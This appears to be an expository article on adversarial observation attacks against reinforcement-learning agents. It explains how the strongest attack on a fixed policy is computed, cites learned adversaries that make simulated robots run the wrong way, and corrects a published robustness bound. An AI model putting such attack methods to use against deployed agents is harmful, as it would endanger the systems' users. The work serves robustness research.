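# Bounding the return lost to observation attacks by how much the policy changes at each state

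## Decision processes with falsified observations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A trained agent turns each observation of its surroundings into an action, so anyone who can alter the observations can change what the agent does. An observation attack deliberately alters the observations, usually slightly, without changing the surroundings. Ordinary sensor noise can have the same effect.

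The reward an agent can lose to an attack depends on how much false observations change its choices. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined a decision problem that includes an adversary, and proved that the loss is at most a constant times the largest change the adversary can cause in the agent's action probabilities. Stating this theorem precisely requires exact definitions of both the loss and the change.

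### States, rewards and the effective horizon

The standard model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ that it takes action $a$ on observing $s$. In an ordinary MDP, the agent observes the state itself. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a special case of a wider model in which the agent's view of the world may be partial or noisy.

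The return is the sum of all future rewards, with each one shrunk according to how late it arrives:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite and gives early rewards more weight. Murphy also interprets it as a survival probability, where the interaction ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$, the interaction lasts about $T$ steps on average, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a horizon of about two seconds. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the horizon is 100 steps, and an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of exactly 100.

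*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definitions of three functions that describe how well a policy does. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, measures how much better or worse action $a$ is than the policy's usual behaviour in state $s$.

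A policy also determines which states the agent visits. The discounted state distribution records this with the same weights as the return:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\bigl[\Pr(s_0 = s) + \gamma \Pr(s_1 = s) + \gamma^2 \Pr(s_2 = s) + \dots\bigr],$$

where $\Pr(s_t = s)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$.

In the survival reading, $d_\pi(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ when the interaction ends. It is large for states the agent reaches early and often, and zero for states it never reaches.

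### The adversary and what it may change

The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues adds a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state $s$ to an ordinary MDP. When the true state is $s$, an adversary $\nu$ picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$. The reward and next state still depend on the true state $s$ and the chosen action. The false observation therefore affects the outcome only through the agent's action, as when a false GPS reading leads a self-driving car to turn into a wall.

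Without the set $B(s)$, the adversary could show anything, and observations would carry no information. Usually $B(s)$ contains every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues let each coordinate of the observation shift by at most $\epsilon$. For Atari games, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, they set $\epsilon$ to 1/255, one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

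Several related models sound similar to the SA-MDP. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with the robust MDP, in which the agent sees the true state but the transition probabilities take their worst allowed values. A robust MDP describes a robot whose mass or friction differs from the design, while an SA-MDP describes one with a faulty position sensor. Two-player games are a third family of models, in which the opponent acts on the environment directly and can push it into a different state.

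Since the true state evolves by its usual rules, an attacked agent is equivalent to an agent with a different policy in the same environment. In state $s$ it acts as $\pi$ would at $\nu(s)$, so its effective policy is $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $\pi\circ\nu$. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, base their whole analysis of attacks on this equivalence. The adversary can only make the agent act in $s$ as $\pi$ already acts somewhere in $B(s)$, so if $\pi$ behaves alike throughout $B(s)$, the adversary cannot usefully change what the agent does. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also use this equivalence and call $\pi$ under the strongest adversary the "worst-case policy".

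The equivalence does a lot of work. Any theorem that compares the returns of two policies in one MDP becomes a theorem about observation attacks, and the bound on the loss comes from exactly such a theorem. The loss itself is the value gap, the policy's value on true observations minus its value under the strongest allowed adversary:

$$V_\pi(s) - \min_{\nu} V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s).$$

The gap is never negative as long as $B(s)$ contains $s$ itself, because the adversary can always show the truth.

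### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gap with an environment small enough to solve by hand. It has three states in a ring, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, and two actions. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state, and action 2 moves it to the next one. The agent earns 1 for moving on from $S_1$ or for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. The list of transitions in their appendix contains misprints, so these rules follow the figure and the values they report. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

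The optimal policy takes action 2 in $S_1$ and action 1 in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 100 from any starting state. If the adversary shows $S_2$ when the true state is $S_1$, and $S_1$ when the true state is $S_2$ or $S_3$, the agent takes the wrong action in every state, staying in $S_1$ and moving in the other two. It never earns anything, so its value falls from 100 to 0.

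A single wrong action in any state loses a reward of 1, but the next state still has value 100. The action-value is therefore $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$, and the advantage is $-1$. The attacked agent makes this mistake at every step over an effective horizon of 100 steps, so these advantages account for the whole loss.

A policy that picks each action with probability one half, whatever it observes, earns a reward half the time, so its value is 50 both on true observations and under attack. Its value gap is zero, but it earns only half of the achievable return. A zero gap therefore doesn't show that a policy is good.

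Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that an SA-MDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, need not have any policy, deterministic or random, that is best from every state. An agent that always takes action 1 is also immune to the attack. Its return is 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$ but 0 from $S_1$, where it stays forever without reward. An agent that always takes action 2 gets about 33 from each state. The other six deterministic policies mix the two actions, so the adversary can trigger the wrong one in every state and hold the return at 0. Only the policy that always takes action 1 gets 100 from both $S_2$ and $S_3$ under attack, but the coin-flipping policy beats it by 50 from $S_1$.

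### Computing the strongest attack

Finding the best policy under attack is hard, but finding the strongest attack on a given policy is a familiar problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP of its own. The states are the same as before. The adversary's "action" in state $s$ is the observation $\hat{s}$ that it shows, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the next state follows the probabilities

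$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a).$$

A large penalty for any observation outside $B(s)$ keeps the adversary within its limits, and standard results about MDPs then apply. In a finite problem, a single deterministic adversary is strongest from every starting state. Memory of past steps would not help the adversary, because the current state contains everything relevant to its problem.

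The value under the strongest attack also has a direct recipe. Take any table $V$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace each entry by

$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr).$$

This is a Bellman operator, a rule that recomputes the value of each state from the next reward and the value of the next state. Zhang and colleagues show that it is a contraction. If two value tables differ by at most $x$ in any entry, they differ by at most $\gamma x$ after one application, because averaging and taking the minimum cannot widen the difference and the discount factor shrinks it. Applying the operator repeatedly to any starting table therefore converges to a single fixed point, which is the policy's value under the strongest adversary. Subtracting this from the policy's ordinary value gives the exact value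 gap.

In the three-state example, the table of zeros is already the fixed point for the optimal policy, because in every state some observation makes the policy choose an action that earns no reward and leads to another state with value zero. In general, each sweep through the states shrinks the error by the factor $\gamma$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, 917 sweeps starting from zeros bring the values within 0.01 of the answer. A computer can do this easily as long as it can list the states.

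For most applications, the adversary's MDP cannot be solved exactly. It has as many states as the original and potentially as many actions as there are states, which, as Sun and colleagues point out, makes it intractable when observations are images. Researchers then use approximate attacks. The simplest ones choose the most damaging observation at each step separately, but Sun and colleagues show that blocking the best action now may do less harm than leading the agent into a trap over many steps.

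Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead used reinforcement learning to train a neural network as the adversary, treating the victim as part of the environment. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, one of the strongest earlier attacks had stopped the agent and left it with a small positive reward, while the learned adversary made it run the wrong way and collect a large negative reward. The same paper describes a gridworld agent that uses an exact table instead of a neural network. An adversary repeatedly sends this agent into a trap by shifting its observed position one cell, so the weakness does not come from neural networks alone.

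The robot result also shows a limit of testing by attack. An attack gives only a lower bound on the value gap, because a stronger attack may still be found. An upper bound requires a proof, and the proof needs a measure of how much the policy responds to a false observation.

### Total variation, KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality

The measure in the theorem is total variation, or TV. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over actions it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

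$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

Total variation runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 on the true observation, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a false one. Each probability changes by 0.2. The total variation is half the sum of these changes, or 0.2, which is the amount of probability that moves from the first action to the second.

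Total variation suits a theorem about lost reward because it limits how much the average of any bounded quantity can change. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) states the general rule that replacing one distribution with another shifts this average by at most the quantity's range times the total variation between them. In the example, if the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which is exactly the maximum shift of 0.2.

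Total variation is awkward to compute for many distributions, and training methods often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, in its place:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

KL divergence is also zero for identical distributions, but it has no upper limit and depends on the order of its arguments. In the example it is 0.092 from the true to the false observation and 0.105 in the other direction. Pinsker's inequality, which Achiam and colleagues use for the same purpose, connects the two measures:

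$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

With a KL divergence of 0.092, the right-hand side is 0.214, slightly above the true total variation of 0.2. A small KL divergence thus guarantees a small total variation. The inequality is useless once the KL divergence exceeds 2, because the right-hand side is then greater than 1 and total variation is always at most 1.

The bound on the value gap uses the worst-state divergence $\delta$. This is the largest total variation distance, over all states $s$, between the policy's action distributions on $s$ and on any observation in $B(s)$. In the three-state example, $\delta$ is 1 for the optimal policy and 0 for the coin-flipping one. A softened policy that takes the optimal action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1 is worth 90 on true observations. The adversary can reverse the two probabilities in every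 state, which reduces the policy's value to 10, so the value gap is 80 and $\delta$ is 0.8. The gap is 100 times $\delta$ for any probability of the optimal action from 0.5 to 1. The factor of 100 is specific to this environment, where a wrong action loses one unit of reward and doesn't affect later rewards.

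## The bound, its proof and its corrected constant

The factor of 100 in the three-state example came from solving one small environment by hand. Zhang and colleagues prove that some such factor exists for every environment with bounded rewards. Their Theorem 5 states that

$$\max_{s}\bigl\{V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\bigr\} \le \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}.$$

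Here $\nu^*$ is the strongest adversary against $\pi$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $\delta$ is the worst-state divergence. The left-hand side is the largest value gap over all starting states.

The constant $\alpha$ depends only on the discount factor and the size of the rewards, not on the policy, the number of states and actions, or the transition probabilities. The perturbation set affects the bound only through $\delta$. An upper limit on $\delta$ therefore limits the loss under every allowed attack, without searching for attacks or modeling the environment.

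This generality can make the bound loose. In the three-state example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, $\alpha$ is 19,802, while the true factor is 100.

The printed constant is also slightly too small. The method of proof is sound, but the derivation omits one factor. Restoring it gives a constant of $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

### The reward term and the state-shift term

A false observation can reduce the agent's return in two ways. The agent may choose an action that gives less reward in the current state, and that action may also lead to a state from which the agent gets less reward later. The proof bounds these two losses separately.

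Let $\pi'$ stand for the attacked policy $\pi\circ\nu^*$, and let $r_\pi(s)$ be the expected immediate reward in state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The weights in the discounted state distribution $d_\pi$ sum to 1, so the value of a policy is its average reward over that distribution times the effective horizon:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r_\pi(s),$$

where $d_\pi$ describes an agent that starts in $s_0$. Writing the same formula for $\pi'$ and subtracting gives the value gap. Adding and subtracting $\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r_{\pi'}(s)$ then splits the gap into two parts:

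$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\bigl[r_\pi(s)-r_{\pi'}(s)\bigr]}_{\text{reward term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \bigl[d_\pi(s)-d_{\pi'}(s)\bigr]\,r_{\pi'}(s)}_{\text{state-shift term}}$$

The reward term is calculated over the states that the unattacked agent visits, with only the actions changed. The state-shift term accounts for the attacked agent visiting different states.

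Zhang and colleagues take this split from a theorem that Achiam and colleagues proved to bound how much a training update can harm a policy. The theorem holds for any real-valued function $f$ of the state, and it replaces the reward $R(s,a,s')$ with $R(s,a,s') + \gamma f(s') - f(s)$. A good choice of $f$ approximates the value function. Zhang and colleagues set $f$ to zero, which leaves the plain reward and the two terms above.

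The reward term is the easier one to bound. In any state $s$,

$$r_\pi(s)-r_{\pi'}(s) = \sum_a \bigl[\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\bigr]\,r(s,a),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$. The absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities sum to twice the total variation, and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, so this is at most $2R_{\max}$ times the total variation in $s$. The total variation is at most $\delta$, so the agent loses at most $2R_{\max}\delta$ per step in this way, and at most

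$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

over the effective horizon. If rewards run from $-1$ to $1$ and $\delta$ is 0.1, the loss per step is at most 0.2.

The state-shift term requires a limit on how far apart the two state distributions can be. Achiam and colleagues derive one from an exact formula:

$$d_{\pi'} - d_\pi = \gamma\,(I-\gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}\,(P_{\pi'}-P_\pi)\,d_\pi.$$

$P_\pi$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under $\pi$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

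- $d_\pi$ gives the states where the unattacked agent spends its time.
- Multiplying by $P_{\pi'}-P_\pi$ gives the change in where the agent goes next from those states. Its entries, taken without their signs, sum to at most $2\delta$, because a change in the action probabilities cannot change the next-state probabilities by more than that.
- The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P_{\pi'} + \gamma^2 P_{\pi'}^2 + \dots$, and follows this displaced probability through all later steps. It can enlarge the total by at most $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.
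- The factor $\gamma$ in front is there because a wrong action changes the state only from the next step on.

The absolute differences between $d_\pi$ and $d_{\pi'}$ therefore sum to at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Each unit of difference can change the average reward by at most $R_{\max}$, and the state-shift term has another $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front, so it is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

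Adding the limits on the two terms gives

$$2R_{\max}\,\delta\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] = \frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

because the bracket over a common denominator has the numerator $(1-\gamma)+\gamma = 1$.

### The missing factor

Zhang and colleagues use the same argument in their published proof, but when they copy the inequality from Achiam and colleagues into their appendix, they omit the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front of the reward term. They therefore bound that term by $2R_{\max}\delta$, which is the most an agent can lose in a single step rather than over the whole effective horizon. Their state-shift term is correct.

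Andam and colleagues pointed out the omission in September 2026, six years after the theorem appeared. They called it a minor error, redid the proof with the factor included, and got $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. Their version also multiplies this constant by the average divergence over states instead of the maximum.

Zhang and colleagues define the discounted state distribution with a leading $1-\gamma$ directly below the inequality, so the reward term needs the missing factor in front. Some authors define the distribution without the $1-\gamma$. Its weights then sum to the effective horizon, and the reward term needs no extra factor.

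The printed constant equals the corrected one multiplied by

$$(1-\gamma)^2+\gamma = 1-\gamma+\gamma^2.$$

This ratio has a minimum of 0.75 at $\gamma = 0.5$, so the printed constant is at most 25% too small. With $R_{\max}=1$, the printed and corrected constants are 6 and 8 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 182 and 200 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 19,802 and 20,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The error falls to 9% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$ because the state-shift term dominates when the horizon is long.

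### A two-state counterexample

The error in the proof doesn't by itself make the theorem false. The limit on the state-shift term is often larger than necessary, and the excess could make up for the reward term's limit being too small. If actions affect the reward but never the next state, for example, the state-shift term is zero and the gap is at most $2R_{\max}\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The printed bound is larger than this for every discount factor, so it holds in all such environments. A counterexample must have both terms close to their limits at once.

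Two states, $G$ and $X$, are enough. In $G$, action $a$ earns $+1$ and keeps the agent in $G$, while action $b$ earns $-1$ and sends it to $X$. In $X$, every action earns $-1$ and keeps the agent there. The policy always takes $a$ when it observes $G$. When it observes $X$, it takes $b$ with probability $\delta$ and $a$ otherwise. Without an adversary, this doesn't lower the return, because both actions have the same effect in $X$.

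The adversary may show the agent $X$ when the true state is $G$. The total variation distance between the policy's action distributions on the two observations is $\delta$, so $\delta$ is also the worst-state divergence. Without an attack, an agent that starts in $G$ stays there and earns 1 at every step, for a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Under attack, it takes action $b$ with probability $\delta$ at each step until it enters $X$.

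Let $g$ be the value gap from $G$. With probability $\delta$, the attacked agent takes action $b$ and earns $-1$ forever instead of $+1$, which costs it $2/(1-\gamma)$. With probability $1-\delta$, it earns the same reward as the unattacked agent and faces the same gap one step later. Therefore

$$g = \delta\,\frac{2}{1-\gamma} + (1-\delta)\,\gamma g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

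With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the attack lowers the policy's value from 2 to about 1.27, a gap of 0.727. This gap exceeds the printed bound of 0.6, which would guarantee a value of at least 1.4 under attack, but is within the corrected bound of 0.8.

The printed bound fails because it allows too little for the reward term, one of the two terms in this gap. The unattacked agent spends all its time in $G$, where the attack lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.8. Over an effective horizon of two steps, this makes the reward term 0.4. The corrected bound allows 0.4 for this term, but the printed bound allows only 0.2. Both bounds allow 0.4 for the state-shift term, which accounts for the remaining 0.327 of the gap. The unused 0.073 is too small to make up the 0.2 shortfall in the reward term.

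The table gives the gap and both bounds for other values of $\delta$ and $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | True gap | Printed bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.727 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.846 | 1.800 | 2.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.667 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.1998 | 0.1980 | 0.2000 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100.5 | 198.0 | 200.0 |

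In this environment, the true gap exceeds the printed bound exactly when the printed bound is below 2, the difference between the best and worst single-step rewards. At $\gamma = 0.5$, this happens for any $\delta$ below one third, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it happens only for $\delta$ below about 0.0001. With a long horizon, even at a modest $\delta$ the attacked agent enters $X$ so early that its loss stops growing in proportion to $\delta$, while the printed bound keeps growing and overtakes it.

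The example also shows that the corrected constant cannot be smaller. The true gap is the corrected bound multiplied by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$, which approaches 1 as $\delta$ shrinks to 0. A bound with any constant below $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ therefore fails in this environment when $\delta$ is small enough.

### A second proof, from the performance difference lemma

The corrected constant also follows from a shorter argument that does not compare state distributions. Achiam and colleagues remark that their inequality becomes exact when $f$ is the value function of the second policy, which here is the attacked one. They had no practical use for this choice, because computing the value function of every candidate policy is impractical for an algorithm that searches over many of them. An upper bound on the gap, however, requires only a limit on how large the values can be.

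With this choice, their theorem becomes the performance difference lemma. Let $\bar{A}(s)$ be the average of the advantages $A_{\pi'}(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s$. Then

$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi'}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\bar{A}(s).$$

Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) proves the result in two pages and credits it to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Kakade and Langford wanted a training method that provably improves a policy at each update, so, like Achiam and colleagues, they had to compare the returns of two policies in one environment.

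Sun's proof introduces a hybrid agent that follows $\pi$ for one step and $\pi'$ from then on. The gap between $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is the gap between $\pi$ and the hybrid plus the gap between the hybrid and $\pi'$.

The hybrid and $\pi'$ differ only in their first action, so the gap between them is $\bar{A}(s_0)$ by the definition of the advantage. The hybrid and $\pi$ take the same first action, so the gap between them is $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V_\pi(s_1)-V_{\pi'}(s_1)$, which is the original gap evaluated at the next state $s_1$.

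Applying the same split to the gap at $s_1$, then at $s_2$, and so on gives one advantage per step, weighted by $\gamma^t$. The remaining gap shrinks to zero as $\gamma^t$ does. Summing the weights for each state gives $d_\pi(s)/(1-\gamma)$, which proves the lemma.

To get from the lemma to a bound, note that the average advantage of a policy over its own actions is zero, because its value is the average of its action-values. Subtracting the attacked policy's average advantage therefore changes nothing:

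$$\bar{A}(s) = \sum_a \bigl[\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\bigr]\,Q_{\pi'}(s,a).$$

The value $V_{\pi'}(s)$ drops out on the right because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. What remains is a change in the average of $Q_{\pi'}(s,a)$, which is at most the range of $Q_{\pi'}(s,a)$ times the total variation. If $\mathrm{sp}(Q)$ is the largest difference in any state between the best and worst action-values, then

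$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi'}(s_0) \le \frac{\delta\;\mathrm{sp}(Q)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Let $R_{\text{hi}}$ and $R_{\text{lo}}$ be the highest and lowest possible rewards. Every action-value lies between $R_{\text{lo}}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\text{hi}}/(1-\gamma)$, so the spread is at most $(R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})/(1-\gamma)$, and

$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi'}(s_0) \le \frac{(R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

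The range of rewards is at most $2R_{\max}$, so this implies the corrected bound. The argument uses no matrices, and the only change needed for continuous actions is to replace the sums over actions with integrals.

Achiam et al. and Andam et al. state the lemma with the two policies swapped. The lemma then averages over the states that the attacked agent visits and uses the action-values of the unattacked policy. The bound has the same form, with the spread of $Q_\pi$ replacing that of $Q_{\pi'}$. This version is easier to calculate because $Q_\pi$ does not depend on the adversary.

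In the three-state example, the spread under the optimal policy is 1 in every state, so the bound is $100\delta$, which equals the true gap. All of the looseness comes from the last step of the proof, which replaces the spread of 1 with 100, the largest spread the reward limits allow. This raises the bound to $10{,}000\delta$, or to $20{,}000\delta$ with $2R_{\max}$ in place of the range.

In the two-state environment, by contrast, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the action-values of the unattacked policy in $G$ are 2 and $-2$. Their spread is the largest possible, so the bound is again 0.8. Under the attacked policy, the action-values in $G$ are 1.64 and $-2$, and their spread gives a bound of 0.727, which equals the actual loss.

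### Using the range of rewards

Replacing $2R_{\max}$ with the range of rewards halves the bound if rewards run from 0 to 1, and divides it by 200 if they run from 99 to 100.

The improvement makes sense because adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, attacked or not. The gap stays the same, so a good bound should too, and using the range of the rewards instead of $R_{\max}$ ensures this. Since shifting the rewards doesn't change the gap, the first proof also gives a bound in terms of the range. Subtracting the midpoint of the rewards from each reward makes the largest absolute reward half the range.

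The usual way to fit a task that can end early into this framework is to add a final state in which the agent earns 0 forever. The range of rewards then has to include 0. For example, if a walking robot earns between 0.9 and 1 at every step until it falls, the range is 1 rather than 0.1, because an attack that makes the robot fall eliminates all of its later rewards.

The scale of the values also matters when comparing bounds from different papers. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so a value is an average reward per step and lies between 0 and the largest reward $R$. In those units the bound is $R\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which has one fewer factor of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, than the same bound on the usual scale. If it is applied to values on the usual scale without conversion, it will be too small by that factor.

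Kakade and Langford's work is more closely connected to the two-state environment. Their training method mixes an old policy with a new one, following the new one with a small probability at each step. The attacked policy in $G$ is also a mixture, taking the usual action with probability $1-\delta$ and the bad one with probability $\delta$. Their guarantee for a mixture with weight $\delta$ contains the denominator $1-\gamma(1-\delta)$, which equals the $1-\gamma+\gamma\delta$ in the formula for the gap. This denominator arises because the change of policy doesn't affect the agent's state until the agent first takes a different action, and the probability that it has not yet done so is multiplied by $1-\delta$ at each step.

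### Certificates and training

The slip matters most to anyone who uses the theorem as a certificate, a proven limit on the loss under any allowed attack. A certificate that is 1% too low is invalid, even if the error is too small to notice in experiments.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) repeats the printed constant in certified bounds for policies whose networks have had some weights removed. One of these bounds multiplies the constant by the average-state divergence. The two-state environment is a counterexample to this version too, because the unattacked agent never leaves $G$, so the average equals $\delta$. Other bounds in the paper replace the divergence with a cruder upper estimate. This may add enough slack to keep the resulting numbers valid, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Raising the constant by 1% repairs the error at the discount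 factor of 0.99 that Pedley and colleagues use in training.

For training, the exact constant has mattered little. The usual methods add a weighted penalty on the divergence to the training objective. As Andam and colleagues note, researchers typically choose the weight by trying several values and then keep it fixed, so they don't use the theorem's constant. Pedley and colleagues, for instance, choose among weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, while the theorem's constant at their discount factor is about 20,000 times the largest reward. Andam and colleagues' own methods, however, explicitly use the corrected constant during training.

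## Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

The corrected bound, $2R_{\max}\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. One factor of the horizon comes from the number of steps at which a false observation can cause a wrong action, and the other from how much reward the agent can still lose after taking one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the squared horizon is 10,000, so with $R_{\max} = 1$, a policy whose action distribution changes by at most 0.001 in total variation could still lose 20 units of return.

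### Chances to deviate and reward left to lose

Both factors are easiest to see without discounting. Suppose the interaction lasts exactly $T$ steps and every reward counts equally. At each step, the attack makes the agent choose a different action with probability at most $\delta$. In the worst case, a wrong action at step $t$ means that the agent earns the lowest possible reward instead of the highest for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, including the current one. Adding this up over all steps gives a loss of at most

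$$(R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})\,\delta\,\bigl[T+(T-1)+\dots+1\bigr] = (R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})\,\delta\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With a reward range of 1 and $\delta = 0.001$, the limit on the loss is 5.05 for 100 steps and 20.1 for 200 steps. Doubling the length doubles both the number of chances to go wrong and the average reward that each mistake can lose, so the limit roughly quadruples. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the same explanation for programs that learn by copying an expert, attributing the square to the learner's inability to recover after its first mistake.

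Each factor can also occur alone. A language model that writes a response of $T$ tokens can deviate at every token, but it receives only one reward, at the end. *Stale but Stable* (2026) contains a short proof that the total variation between two policies' distributions over whole responses is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. The proof changes one policy into the other a step at a time, and each change adds at most the average divergence at that step. The sum is at most $T\delta$, so the expected reward falls by at most $T\delta$ times its range.

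*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives an example of the opposite case, where the loss grows only linearly with the effective horizon because the imitator has a single chance to deviate from the expert. At the one decision that matters, one action leads to a state that earns 1 forever, and the other to a state that earns $-1$ forever. The expert takes the good action with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.85, so the total variation is 0.05. The imitator loses $0.1\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 9.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

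The worst-state bound allows a loss of 1,000 here because it treats every step as equally dangerous. The average-state divergence is much smaller than 0.05, because the first state has a weight of only $1-\gamma$ in the discounted state distribution. With this average, the bound is 10, almost exactly the true loss. Xu and colleagues conclude from the example that the square of the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case. The example establishes this for bounds that use the average total variation. The evidence for worst-state bounds comes from the two-state environment, where the attack gets a new chance at every step and the damage is permanent.

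### The coupling bound

The sum over steps counts some losses more than once. It includes the loss of all remaining reward after a mistake at step 3, and again after a mistake at step 7, although an agent that has already lost everything has nothing left to lose. A coupling removes this double counting. It runs two random processes side by side with shared randomness, so that they agree as often as possible. Here the processes are the unattacked agent and the attacked one:

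1. Both agents start in the same state.
2. For each action, take the smaller of the two agents' probabilities. These numbers sum to one minus the total variation, which is at least $1-\delta$. With that probability, both agents take the same action, drawn from this shared part. Otherwise each draws from what remains of its own distribution. Each agent, viewed alone, still follows its own policy exactly.
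3. If the actions match, both agents receive the same reward and move to the same next state, because the environment responds only to the true state and the action. They then repeat step 2.
4. If the actions differ, assume the worst from then on: the unattacked agent always earns the highest reward and the attacked agent the lowest.

Counting steps from zero, the agents have made $t+1$ choices by the time they receive the reward of step $t$. They are still together with probability at least $(1-\delta)^{t+1}$, so their expected rewards differ by at most the reward range times $1-(1-\delta)^{t+1}$. Summing these differences with the discount weights gives

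$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi'}(s_0) \le \frac{(R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)} \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

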